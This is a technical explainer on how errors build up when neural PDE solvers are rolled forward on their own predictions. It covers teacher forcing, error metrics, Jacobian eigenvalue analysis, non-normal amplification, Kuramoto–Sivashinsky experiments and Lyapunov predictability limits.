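# Error accumulation when a neural solver is rolled forward on its own output

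## How a neural solver is run forward in time

A neural solver, also called an emulator or surrogate, is a neural network that simulates a physical system, such as a flowing liquid or a warming metal bar, one time step at a time. It takes the system's present state as input and predicts the state a moment later. To see further ahead, the user feeds each prediction back in as the next input, a process called a rollout. The predictions are never exactly right, so from the second step on, the network's input already contains an error. Over tens or hundreds of steps, the errors can build up until the simulation is wrong or its values grow without bound (a blow-up).

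### Equations, states and the flow map

The systems in question obey partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate how fast a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. The heat equation,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = c\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2},$$

describes the temperature $u(x,t)$ along a bar. Its right-hand side is positive in a cold dip and negative on a hot bump, so dips and bumps flatten out, faster for larger $c$. The advection equation,

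$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + a\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0,$$

describes something like a patch of dye that a steady current carries downstream: the profile moves at speed $a$ and keeps its shape. Neither equation has a unique solution until one adds an initial condition (the profile at time zero) and boundary conditions (what happens at the ends of the bar), as Lee (2023), in *Autoregressive Renaissance in Neural PDE Solvers*, explains in an introduction to the subject.

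Very few PDEs have a solution that can be written as a formula, so computers approximate the solutions. A classical solver lays a grid of points over the region, stores the value of $u$ at each point, and moves all the values forward by a small time step $\Delta t$. The state is the full set of stored values at one instant, and it can be large. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Park, Koric and colleagues, 2026) compares seven networks on data sets that include fluid flows. In one of the fluid data sets, a state holds two velocity components and a pressure at each point of a 128 by 128 grid, which makes 49,152 numbers.

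The flow map, written $\Phi_{\Delta t}$, takes the true state at one time to the true state one step later. For advection, it shifts the profile by $a\Delta t$. For the heat equation, it multiplies each sine wave $\sin(kx)$ in the profile by $e^{-ck^2\Delta t}$, so short waves shrink much faster than long ones. As long as the equation does not change with time, applying the flow map $n$ times gives exactly the state at time $n\Delta t$. Rollouts rely on this property, and a solver that matched the flow map perfectly could run for any number of steps without error.

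### What the network learns, and from what

A neural solver is an imperfect copy, $f_\theta \approx \Phi_{\Delta t}$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The examples for training usually come from a classical solver. Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, describes the standard procedure: draw random initial conditions, run the solver from each one, save the states along the way, and cut these trajectories into pairs of neighbouring states. Some users throw away the first stretch of each trajectory so that the data show the system in its typical regime. Some keep only every tenth state, say, and so get a network that takes longer steps than the solver did. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to make the average squared error over the pairs as small as possible:

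$$L(\theta) = \text{average over pairs of } \;\| f_\theta(u_n) - u_{n+1} \|^2 .$$

Many neural solvers are neural operators, networks that learn a map from one function to another instead of from one list of grid values to another. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) repeatedly splits a field into waves, multiplies the longest ones by trained weights and puts the field back together, with simpler nonlinear operations between repetitions. DeepONet uses two networks, a branch that turns the input field into coefficients and a trunk that supplies one basis function for each coefficient. Its prediction is the sum of the basis functions weighted by the coefficients.

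The attraction of a neural solver is speed, which matters to an engineer who may need thousands of simulations to optimise a shape. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the FNO, reported 0.005 seconds for a fluid problem on a 256 by 256 grid, against 2.2 seconds for a classical solver. However, Köhler cites a 2024 meta-analysis by McGreivy and Hakim which found that much of this literature measures speed against weak or badly tuned classical solvers, and that the advantage often shrinks or disappears against a good one. Where a real advantage remains, it is useful only if the network's output can be trusted for as long as the user wants to simulate.

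### True inputs in training, predicted inputs in use

In the loss above, every input $u_n$ is a true state from the training data. Machine learning researchers call this teacher forcing. In use, only the first input is true:

$$\hat u_0 = u_0, \qquad \hat u_{n+1} = f_\theta(\hat u_n),$$

where the hat marks a prediction. The two formulas differ by one symbol, the hat on the input, and most of the trouble with rollouts comes from it.

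Teacher forcing keeps the training signal steady because errors cannot pile up during training, as *High-Fidelity Industrial Crash Dynamics Prediction via Geometry-Aware Operator Learning* (2026) notes for simulated car crashes. It also takes less computation than the alternative described by Farenga and Manzoni (2026) in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, which is to run a rollout of many steps and compute gradients back through all of them. The computation this requires grows with the length of the rollout. But a loss built only from true inputs measures one-step error, the error of a single prediction from a true state, and does not measure what $f_\theta$ does with an input that is slightly off. *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability* (2026) compares the two formulas for a network that predicts stress in a material, and uses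 the usual machine-learning name for the mismatch, exposure bias. Exposure bias is a case of distribution shift, because the states a network meets in its own rollout differ from the ones in its training data.

### One frame, several frames, or a whole window

So far each call to the network has produced one new state, or frame, but other arrangements are common. Some networks read several past frames at once. In the rollouts of *Mesh-Native Tokenisation* (2026), the network starts from six true frames. Each prediction then replaces the oldest frame in the input, so from the seventh call on the network reads only its own output.

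A network can also output several frames per call. If it outputs $n$ frames per call, frame $j$ of the rollout comes from call number $j/n$, rounded up. With 20 frames per call, frame 47 is the seventh frame of the third call. The purpose is to feed predictions back into the network less often. A rollout of 100 frames takes 99 calls on predicted inputs at one frame per call, but only four at 20 frames per call. Each of those four calls is harder to get right, though, because the network has to predict further ahead.

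In the extreme case, the network predicts a whole time window in a single call, so nothing is fed back within the window. Predicting past the training horizon, the last time that the training trajectories cover, is harder, and there are two ways to do it. One is to query the same network at times later than any in its training data. The other is to restart, using the predicted state at the end of one window as the initial condition for the next, which is again a rollout but with very long steps.

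In *A Multimodal PDE Foundation Model for Prediction and Scientific Text Descriptions*, Negrini, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one model on many equations over times 0 to 5, then restarted it from its own prediction at time 5 to predict times 5 to 10. In the first window, the average error for their group of PDEs, which includes heat and advection, was 1.85%. In the second, it was 8.65% for the heat equation and 29.3% for advection, whose solutions often have sharp edges, so that slightly misplacing an edge produces a large error. These are favourable cases, because they showed restarts only for equations whose state at time 5 still looked like a training initial condition. Otherwise, the restarted model might face an input unlike anything in its training data. *Transfer Learning Enhanced DeepONet for Long-Time Prediction of Evolution Equations* (2022) reports that errors rose rapidly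 with time when a DeepONet trained on a short interval was restarted repeatedly.

Predicting a whole window at once is more accurate on some problems, and stepping through it frame by frame is more accurate on others. In *TI-DeepONet*, Nayak and Goswami (2025) trained both kinds of model on the early part of each simulation and tested them on the rest, without restarting the whole-window kind. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which waves steepen, DeepONet ended with a relative error of 0.33 as a whole-window predictor and 1.72 as a one-step solver. On a problem with a rotating, slowly spreading blob, the FNO ended with an error of 0.81 when predicting the whole window and 0.04 when stepping.

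### Measuring the error

Those figures are relative $L_2$ errors, the size of the error divided by the size of the true field:

$$\text{relative } L_2 = \frac{\|\hat u - u\|}{\|u\|}, \qquad \|u\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i u_i^2}\,.$$

A relative error of 0.05 means an error of 5%. Relative error makes a prediction look better than it is when the field has a large constant part. For example, if a pressure field has mean 100 and typically varies by 1 around it, a prediction of 100 everywhere misses all the variation but still has a relative error of about 1%.

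The variance-scaled root mean square error (VRMSE) avoids this by dividing by the field's own variation:

$$\text{VRMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of } (\hat u - u)^2}{\text{variance of } u}}\,.$$

The flat pressure field now scores 1. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) notes that any prediction consisting only of the mean also scores 1, so a rollout with a VRMSE above 1 is doing worse than a constant field. Park and colleagues treat values above 10 as a sign of catastrophic failure. Values between 1 and 10 are harder to interpret. A prediction with realistic, sharp structure in all the wrong places scores about 1.4 (the square root of 2), worse than a constant field, so a network can keep its VRMSE down by blurring its predictions. Park and colleagues also warn that a mediocre model may look stable because its predictions are overly smooth and close to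 the mean.

Papers also compute the variance differently. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* computes it over all of space and time together, while Park and colleagues compute it over space, separately for each frame. For a field that decays, like heat in a bar, the per-frame version divides by a smaller and smaller number, so the score can rise even when the error doesn't change. Köhler notes more generally that scores which average over time, space and channels in different orders are different measures, even when they share a name.

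Time to decorrelation instead measures how long a rollout continues to resemble the true solution. At each step, one computes the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true fields, which is 1 when their patterns match and near 0 when they are unrelated, and notes when it falls below a threshold. *DiffusionRollout* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.9 and reports the share of the rollout completed before that point. *Learnable-Differentiable Finite Volume Solver for Accelerated Simulation of Flows* (2025) uses 0.8 and adds up all the time spent above it, so a rollout that falls below the threshold and later recovers also gets credit for the time after it recovers. Correlation ignores amplitude, so a prediction with the right pattern at half the true amplitude still scores 1.

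The period an error score covers matters as much as its formula. A next-step score starts every prediction from true data, so it leaves out the error that accumulates over a rollout. Even two rollout scores can differ widely. Park and colleagues compared the average error over frames 10 to 20 with the average over the full run, up to frame 55 or 100, and the full-run average was larger in 140 of 144 cases. The "true" data in these formulas is usually the output of another solver. Köhler found cases in which a network's rollout came closer to a high-accuracy reference than the cruder solver that had produced its training data did. A test against that cruder solver would have counted part of the improvement as error.

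### What classical solvers have that a trained network lacks

Classical solvers accumulate error as well. Each step replaces derivatives with approximations on the grid, and the next step starts from the slightly wrong result. In chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly, even the numerical solver eventually diverges from the exact trajectory, as *An Inverse Scattering Inspired Fourier Neural Operator for Time-Dependent PDE Learning* (2025) notes. But a good classical scheme has two properties that can often be proved before it is run.

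Consistency means that, as the grid spacing $\Delta x$ and the time step shrink, the error made in one step shrinks faster than the time step. The errors added over a fixed time therefore sum to less and less, even though covering that time takes more steps. Stability means that existing errors do not grow out of control from step to step. Under the Lax equivalence theorem of 1956, a consistent scheme for a linear equation converges to the true solution exactly when it is stable.

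Köhler works through the heat equation, where stability comes down to a single number. The simplest scheme updates each grid value from its old value and its two neighbours:

$$u_i^{\text{new}} = u_i + \frac{r}{2}\,(u_{i-1} - 2u_i + u_{i+1}), \qquad r = \frac{2c\,\Delta t}{\Delta x^2}.$$

Each step multiplies an error that zigzags, up at one grid point and down at the next, by $1-2r$. At $r = 0.9$ the factor is $-0.8$, so the error dies out, but more slowly than it should, since the true flow map would cut it to about 1% of its size in one step. At $r = 1.1$ the factor is $-1.2$, and after 50 steps an error of one thousandth has grown to about nine. The scheme is stable only for $r \le 1$. A different scheme, which takes the neighbour differences from the new values instead of the old ones, multiplies the zigzag by $1/(1+2r)$ and is stable for any step size, but it requires solving a system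 of equations at every step.

For advection, the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy (CFL) condition limits the time step of a standard explicit scheme. Nothing may travel further in one step than the grid points the update reads. Lee lists freedom from this condition as an advantage of neural solvers, but Köhler's experiments suggest that it depends on the network's design. Networks built from small local filters failed once the profile moved further in a step than the filters could reach, while the FNO, which reads the whole domain, was barely affected.

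A trained network is not guaranteed to be consistent or stable. Consistency lets the user of a classical solver reduce the error by shrinking the time step; with a first-order scheme, halving the step roughly halves the final error. A network's one-step error is set by training. Most networks work at one fixed time step, and a version retrained for half the step would need twice as many steps, each with its own error. The stability factor $1-2r$ holds for every state because the classical scheme is linear, whereas a network may shrink a small error in one state and magnify the same error in another. Lee calls this lack of guarantees a major barrier for neural operators. Farenga and Manzoni, however, prove a counterpart to the classical result for networks that learn the system's rate of change. The error of a whole trajectory is at most a constant times the error in the learned rate, and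 the constant depends on how sharply the learned rate responds to changes in its input. The one-step loss has no term that keeps this constant small.

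## How each step adds error and carries old error forward

After the first step of a rollout, the error in each new state has two parts. One is the error the network would have made even if its input had been the true state. The other is the error already in the input, which the step can enlarge, shrink or move to a different place on the grid.

### The recursion

Write $e_n = \hat u_n - u_n$ for the error after $n$ steps, and $d_n = f_\theta(u_n) - \Phi_{\Delta t}(u_n)$ for the one-step error at the true state $u_n$. Subtracting the true next state from the predicted one, then adding and subtracting $f_\theta(u_n)$, gives

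$$e_{n+1} = \underbrace{f_\theta(\hat u_n) - f_\theta(u_n)}_{\text{propagated error}} + \underbrace{f_\theta(u_n) - \Phi_{\Delta t}(u_n)}_{\text{one-step error } d_n}.$$

This is exact. The propagated error compares the network with itself on two inputs, so it depends only on how the network responds to a change in its input, and not on whether its predictions are right. For a small error, that response is close to linear:

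$$e_{n+1} = d_n + J_n e_n + O(\|e_n\|^2).$$

Here $J_n$ is the update Jacobian at $u_n$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$th predicted value per unit change in the $j$th input value. Training does not produce $J_n$, because it computes derivatives of the network with respect to its weights rather than its inputs. The last term scales with the square of the error, so it hardly matters when the error is a thousandth of the size of the field but can outweigh the other terms when the error is half that size.

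A rollout starts from a true state, so $e_0 = 0$ and $e_1 = d_0$. Applying the linear recursion twice more gives $e_3 \approx d_2 + J_2 d_1 + J_2 J_1 d_0$, and in general

$$e_n \approx d_{n-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} J_{n-1} J_{n-2} \cdots J_{i+1}\, d_i .$$

The solver adds a new error at each step, and every later step multiplies that error by its Jacobian. After 100 steps, the error from the first step has been multiplied by 99 Jacobians, and the error from the last step by none.

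A network can have tiny one-step errors and still have a very inaccurate Jacobian. Suppose a state is just two numbers, the true map is $(u_1, u_2) \to (0.9u_1, 0.5u_2)$, and every training state has $u_2 = 0$. A network that computes $(0.9u_1, 3u_2)$ then fits the training data perfectly. But if rounding puts an error of one millionth into $u_2$, that error passes 1 after 13 steps. *On instabilities in neural network-based physics simulators* (Floryan, 2024) analyses this situation for linear systems. Training does not change the network's response in directions where the data have no energy, so the random initial weights determine that response. Common ways of choosing those weights can make it unstable.

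### A bound on the total error

To get from vectors to a single number, suppose that the one-step error never exceeds a size $\varepsilon$ and that a step never stretches the difference between two inputs by more than a factor $a$. (Mathematicians call the smallest such factor the Lipschitz constant.) The recursion then implies $\|e_{n+1}\| \le a\|e_n\| + \varepsilon$, and adding up the geometric series gives

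$$\|e_n\| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{n-1}) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{a^n - 1}{a - 1},$$

or simply $n\varepsilon$ when $a = 1$. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs*, prove a version that also allows for an error in the starting state, which adds $a^n\|e_0\|$. For a one-step error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound works out as follows:

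| Amplification factor $a$ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.05 | 0.013 | 2.6 | 346 |

After ten steps the three rows are within a factor of two of each other, so it would be hard to distinguish them in a short test. After 100 steps, the same one-step error allows a total error 260 times larger at $a = 1.05$ than at $a = 0.9$. When $a$ is below one, old errors shrink as fast as new ones are added, and the total never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-a)$ however long the rollout. *IADR* (2026), which introduces a neural operator for moving interfaces, proves the same split between bounded error below one and growing error at one or above.

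The factor $a$ also determines how many extra steps a more accurate network allows before the error bound reaches a given level. At $a = 1$, cutting the one-step error tenfold allows ten times as many steps. At $a = 1.05$, it adds only about 47 steps.

Actual errors are usually smaller than the bound, which assumes that every step adds the largest one-step error, that existing error is always stretched by the largest factor in any direction, and that all the errors point the same way. If 100 one-step errors of size 0.001 point in unrelated directions and $a = 1$, they typically add up to about 0.01, not 0.1. The last assumption may overstate the error only slightly in practice, because consecutive states are similar and a network tends to make nearly the same mistake on each. The other two can overstate it a lot. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) states that errors grow geometrically whenever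 the factor is above one, but the inequality only allows such growth and doesn't prove that it happens. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (2026) correctly draws the weaker conclusion that a small one-step error does not guarantee a stable rollout when the factor is one or more.

The bound can be too optimistic because the same work's proof requires the true and predicted states to both stay inside a region where $\varepsilon$ and $a$ apply. The one-step error matters only at true states, which resemble the training data, but the factor $a$ must also hold at the predicted states. When a rollout is going wrong, those states may be unlike any at which $a$ was measured.

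### Eigenvalues below one and temporary growth

Measuring $a$ is hard because it covers every pair of states in a region. Computing the Jacobian at a single state is easier, and its eigenvalues are the usual summary. An eigenvector is a pattern that the Jacobian rescales without changing its shape, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. For example, the zigzag error in the simple heat-equation scheme is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $1 - 2r$. The magnitude $|\lambda|$ gives the growth, and if $\lambda$ is complex, the pattern also oscillates. If every step had the same Jacobian and all its eigenvalues had magnitudes below one, every small error would eventually die out.

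Before it dies out, it can grow a great deal. Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, work through a two-component example. A case of it with convenient numbers is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose each step multiplies the error by the matrix with rows (0.9, 4) and (0, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, so each component would shrink on its own. But each step also adds four times the second component to the first. An error of size 1 in the second component alone produces an error in the first of 4.0 after one step, 5.6 after two and 6.0 after three. The error in the first component then shrinks, but it doesn't fall below 1 until step 22. Replacing the 4 with a larger number raises the peak without changing the eigenvalues.

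This kind of growth can occur when a matrix is non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other. In a rollout the effect lasts, because every step adds new error. If each step adds $\varepsilon$ to the second component above, the accumulated error settles at about $80\varepsilon$, whereas it could not exceed $10\varepsilon$ for a normal matrix with the same eigenvalues.

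A matrix's largest singular value, 4.13 here, is the most it can stretch a vector in one step. Using it as $a$ gives a bound that always holds for the linear recursion but is useless in this example, because $4.13^{100}$ is more than $10^{61}$ while the real error levels off. Using the largest eigenvalue instead underestimates the error.

In a real rollout, the Jacobian also changes from step to step, so errors can grow indefinitely even if its eigenvalues are below one at every state. For example, the matrices [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]] both have two eigenvalues of 0.5, but alternating between them multiplies some errors by about 4.5 every two steps.

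The full Jacobian can be impractically large. For the flow data set with 49,152 numbers per state, it would have 2.4 billion entries. But the directions of fastest growth can be found without writing it out. In *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, Winkler and Denhard (2025) found such directions for Pangu-Weather, a neural weather model from Huawei, using only forecasts. They add a small random disturbance to the starting weather, run the model, and subtract an undisturbed forecast. They then remove any part of the result that lies along directions already tried, and use the rest as the next disturbance. Each run adds a row and a column to a small matrix, whose singular vectors, translated back into weather maps, approximate the fastest-growing disturbances. The patterns they found grew from the start of the forecast. The method recovers the fastest-growing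 directions well and the shrinking ones poorly, and it becomes less accurate over longer forecast windows, where growth is no longer linear.

### Twenty-nine models of one chaotic equation

The use of the Jacobian to explain failing rollouts goes back some years. *Long-time predictive modeling of nonlinear dynamical systems using neural networks* (2018) already traced error growth to the network's Jacobian and added a penalty on the size of its entries to the training loss, with the warning that too heavy a penalty raises the one-step error. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, go further and propose the largest eigenvalue as a check that a user can make before running any rollout. They tested it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation,

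$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} \;-\; \frac{\partial^4 u}{\partial x^4} \;-\; u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x},$$

which models flame fronts and thin films of liquid running down a slope, among other things. The second-derivative term has the opposite sign to the one in the heat equation, so it makes bumps grow instead of flattening them. The fourth-derivative term damps short waves. Between them, a small wave $\sin(kx)$ grows at the rate $k^2 - k^4$, which peaks at 0.25 per unit time near $k = 0.7$ and is hugely negative for short waves. The term $u\,\partial u/\partial x$ moves energy from the long, growing waves to the short, damped ones and so keeps the solution bounded.

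How complicated the solution looks depends on the length of the domain. *Lyapunov exponents of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky PDE* (Edson, Bunder and colleagues, 2019) shows a steady travelling wave at length 12, interacting chaotic cells at length 36 and something close to turbulence at length 100. At length 100, a small difference between two solutions grows exponentially at an average rate of 0.088 per unit time (the leading Lyapunov exponent).

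Ainslie and colleagues used length 100 with 1,024 grid points and a time step of 0.001, the same step as the solver that produced the data. They trained on 150,000 states and ran rollouts of 100,000 steps. Two of their 29 models are direct-step models, an FNO and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain network of fully connected layers), which output the next state. The other 27 are integration-constrained. In these, the network $\mathcal N$ predicts a rate of change, and a classical integration formula uses it to advance the state. The simplest formula is Euler's:

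$$\hat u_{n+1} = \hat u_n + \Delta t\,\mathcal N(\hat u_n).$$

Others call the network several times per step and combine the results. The 27 models also cover both architectures and four training losses, though not in every combination.

The constraint has an immediate effect on the Jacobian. For a direct-step model, $J$ is simply the Jacobian of the network and can be anything. For the Euler model it is

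$$J = I + \Delta t\, A,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ is the Jacobian of the learned rate. With a time step of 0.001, the eigenvalues of $J$ have to lie close to one unless those of $A$ are very large. Ainslie and colleagues show that such a $J$ is also nearly normal, because its departure from normality is proportional to $\Delta t^2$. Temporary growth of the kind described above is therefore a small correction for these models. No such argument covers the direct-step ones.

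Because an eigenvalue is a factor per step, they converted it into a growth rate per unit time, $\sigma = \ln|\lambda_{\max}|/\Delta t$. The two direct-step models had rates of 48.1 and 60.2. None of the other 27 exceeded 0.34. At a rate of 48 an error doubles about every 14 steps, and at 0.34 it takes about 2,000. These are six of the models:

| Model | Training loss | Largest eigenvalue | Growth rate | Error after 10 steps |
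|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct MLP | one-step | 1.0493 | 48.1 | 0.59 |
| Direct FNO | one-step | 1.0620 | 60.2 | 0.034 |
| Euler MLP | one-step | 1.00018 | 0.18 | 0.0013 |
| Euler FNO | one-step | 1.00020 | 0.20 | 0.00011 |
| Euler MLP | with Jacobian term | 1.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00039 |
| Euler FNO | with Jacobian term | 1.00021 | 0.21 | 0.000018 |

The direct MLP's rollout lost all resemblance to the true solution within a few tens of steps, and the direct FNO's within a few hundred. The Euler models' errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The Euler MLP's predictions took about 10,000 steps to become unrelated to the true solution, and the Euler FNO's were still related to it at that point.

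The eigenvalues account for little of this gap over the first ten steps. By the geometric formula, ten steps at a factor of 1.0493 multiply a constant one-step error by 12.5, compared with 10 at a factor of one. Yet after ten steps, the direct MLP's error was about 460 times the Euler MLP's. Unless non-normal growth explains the rest, nearly all of the gap at that point came from larger one-step errors. A likely reason is that the state barely changes in 0.001 time units, so a direct-step model has to learn to copy its input almost perfectly, whereas an Euler model copies it by construction. The eigenvalues matter more over longer rollouts. Over 100 steps, a factor of 1.0493 multiplies a constant one-step error by about 2,500 instead of 100, at least in the linear formula.

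### The linear law and where it fails

For the integration-constrained models, the sum of Jacobian products becomes very simple. If every $J$ is close to the identity, each one-step error passes through the later steps almost unchanged, so the total is just the sum of the one-step errors. And since the state hardly changes between steps, those errors are nearly identical. After $p$ steps the error is then about $p$ times the error after one:

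$$\|e_p\| \approx p\,|\lambda_{\max}|\,\|e_1\|, \qquad |\lambda_{\max}| \approx 1.$$

The derivation requires $p\,\Delta t$ to be much smaller than one, which means far fewer than 1,000 steps here. Ainslie and colleagues checked the law at 2, 11, 101 and 1,001 steps. The errors of the integration-constrained models followed it closely at 2 and 11, scattered around it at 101, and departed from it in both directions at 1,001, about where the derivation stops applying. The errors of the direct-step models also followed the law at first, but rose above it after about 10 steps for the MLP and 100 for the FNO. Later they fell below it, because they had reached their ceiling while the predicted error kept rising.

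The agreement supports the picture of near-identical errors adding up. It is much weaker evidence about the eigenvalue, because $|\lambda_{\max}|$ is almost exactly one for these models. Ainslie and colleagues also used the geometric formula, with the measured one-step error and eigenvalue, to predict each explicit model's error after ten steps, and the predictions matched. But at an eigenvalue of 1.0002 the formula multiplies the one-step error by 10.009 instead of 10, so, as they acknowledge, the test barely checks amplification.

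Ainslie and colleagues also say that small differences in the largest eigenvalue rank the integration-constrained models by error growth. In their table, however, the eigenvalue does not rank the models by accuracy. The Euler MLP trained with the Jacobian term has a smaller eigenvalue than the corresponding FNO but about 21 times the FNO's error after ten steps. They also discuss two FNOs with almost the same eigenvalue and different errors. One has a smaller one-step error, and its accumulated error lies mostly outside the directions that the Jacobian stretches most, which they say explains the difference.

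### The trace shortcut

Computing all the eigenvalues of a large Jacobian is expensive, so Ainslie and colleagues propose an estimate. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. If all $m$ of them are nearly equal, the largest is close to the average:

$$|\lambda_{\max}| \approx \frac{|\mathrm{Tr}(J)|}{m}.$$

Randomised methods can estimate the trace from products of $J$ with random vectors, without forming the matrix.

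The shortcut can miss a single large eigenvalue because it gives only the average. If 1,023 eigenvalues equal 1 and one equals 1.05, the average is 1.00005, even though error in that one direction would grow enough to ruin the rollout. The shortcut works only if the user already knows that the eigenvalues are tightly clustered. Ainslie and colleagues rule it out for their direct-step models because most of the eigenvalues lie near zero and a few are above one.

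### A loss that includes the Jacobian

Ainslie and colleagues add a term to the one-step loss to account for how errors travel. Besides the size of the one-step error $d_n$, their loss includes the size of $J d_n$, which is that error after it has passed through the Jacobian $J$. The new term approximates what this step's error will contribute to the error one step later.

They measured growth by fitting a power law, error proportional to $t^\alpha$, over the first 100 steps. The new loss lowered the exponent for all three FNOs they compared, from 0.956 to 0.916 with Euler's formula, and from 0.946 to 0.927 and from 0.998 to 0.965 with two more accurate integration formulas. These changes are modest, since lowering the exponent by 0.04 reduces the growth over 100 steps by about 17%. The overall level of error fell much more. After ten steps, the Euler FNO's error was about six times smaller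 with the new loss than without it.

It is not obvious why the error grew more slowly. With a time step of 0.001, $J$ is so close to the identity that $J d_n$ is nearly the same vector as $d_n$, so the new term largely repeats the old one. The largest eigenvalue of the FNOs also barely changed. Ainslie and colleagues attribute the slower growth to a change in the direction of the accumulated error, away from the directions that the Jacobian stretches most. The comparison uses only one trained network per setting, so some of the difference could be chance. Several of the MLPs trained with the loss still became unstable in the longest rollouts because their one-step errors were too large, even though their eigenvalues were among the smallest of all.

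### When an eigenvalue near one means little

A network that always predicts a rate of zero gives $\hat u_{n+1} = \hat u_n$. Its Jacobian is the identity, so its eigenvalues all equal one and it never blows up, even though it captures none of the dynamics. Ainslie and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, the constraint puts the eigenvalues near one for any learned rate with a moderate Jacobian, including one that describes the wrong dynamics.

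They answer this by looking at how far the largest eigenvalue is from one. The fastest-growing wave of the linear part of the equation grows by a factor of 1.00025 per step, an excess over one of 0.00025. The two Euler models trained with the ordinary loss come within a factor of 1.5 of that excess, which suggests that these models learned something about the real growth rate. Across all 24 models with explicit formulas, however, the excess ranges from 0.00001 to 0.00034. The reference value of 0.00025 also leaves out the effect of $u\,\partial u/\partial x$, so it gives only a rough scale.

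The mismatch is clearer for short waves. The true equation damps the finest wave on this grid to almost nothing within a single step, so that wave's eigenvalue is practically zero. The learned models have no eigenvalue near zero, so they carry fine-scale errors forward almost unchanged where the real dynamics would erase them. An Euler step with the correct damping rate would multiply the finest wave by about −1,070 and blow up at once. The learned Euler models avoid this only because their predicted rates hardly respond to fine waves, which Ainslie and colleagues connect with spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit fine structure poorly.

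The other large reservation is the small time step. At 0.001, a network needs as many steps as the solver it is meant to replace, and part of the appeal of neural solvers is that they can take longer ones. With a longer step, $\Delta t\,A$ is no longer small, so the constraint no longer keeps the eigenvalues near one. Shortening the step does not reduce the total growth over a fixed time either. Zhang and colleagues show, for an Euler update of a compressed state, that the bound on amplification over a time $T$ approaches $e^{LT}$ as the step shrinks, where $L$ measures how sharply the learned rate responds to its input.

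Ainslie and colleagues did train a few models at longer steps. Some of these used an implicit Euler formula, which evaluates the learned rate at the new state instead of the old one and solves for the new state by iteration. If $A$ has an eigenvalue $\nu$, the explicit formula turns it into $1 + \Delta t\,\nu$ and the implicit one into $1/(1 - \Delta t\,\nu)$, much as in the two classical schemes for the heat equation. The implicit models had lower growth rates and lower errors at all three step sizes:

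| Time step | Explicit growth rate | Implicit growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.243 | 0.187 |

The implicit model at step 0.1 has a largest eigenvalue of 1.0189, which makes it unstable by the usual criterion. However, it stayed stable and physically plausible for the whole rollout. Its growth rate is close to that of the equation, and nonlinear effects stop errors from growing once they are large. A user who looked only at the raw eigenvalues might have grouped it with the direct MLP, whose largest eigenvalue is 1.0493 but whose growth rate is about 260 times higher.

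All of this evidence comes from one equation in one space dimension, and the comparison includes only two direct-step networks. Ainslie and colleagues computed the Jacobian's eigenvalues at the start of the rollout and found similar values for 100 random starting states, but they did not track the Jacobian during the rest of the rollout.

In *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested solvers on the same equation, on a shorter domain and with a time step 250 times longer. All of their networks add a predicted change to the current state, so they share the identity term of the Euler models. Some of them still amplified their own errors many times more than the true dynamics would have. Bangera and Gupta also object to the eigenvalue check itself. In a chaotic system the true flow map stretches errors too, so we would expect even a perfect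 network to have an eigenvalue above one. Finding one therefore does not show whether the growth comes from the network or from the physics.

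## Error growth that comes from the physics, and growth the model adds

In a chaotic system, two true solutions that start almost identically soon become very different. Even a perfect solver drifts away from the true trajectory if its starting state is wrong in the tenth decimal place. To judge a neural solver, one has to know how fast the error would have grown with a perfect solver.

### How long a perfect solver could stay on track

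The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures this natural growth. It is the average exponential rate at which a tiny difference $e_0$ between two solutions grows:

$$\|e(t)\| \approx \|e_0\|\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

A system has one exponent for each number in its state. The largest soon dominates the error growth, and a positive largest exponent is the usual sign of chaos. Each exponent is an average along a whole trajectory, unlike the eigenvalues that Ainslie and colleagues computed at single states.

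Setting the error equal to the largest one the user will tolerate, and solving for $t$, gives the predictability time:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\text{tolerance}}{\|e_0\|}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, an initial error of 0.0001 and a tolerance of 0.1, $T$ is about 69 time units. Making the starting state ten times more accurate adds only 23 time units. Even with no other error, rounding limits $T$ to about 345 time units, because a computer that stores about 16 significant digits starts with an error near $10^{-16}$.

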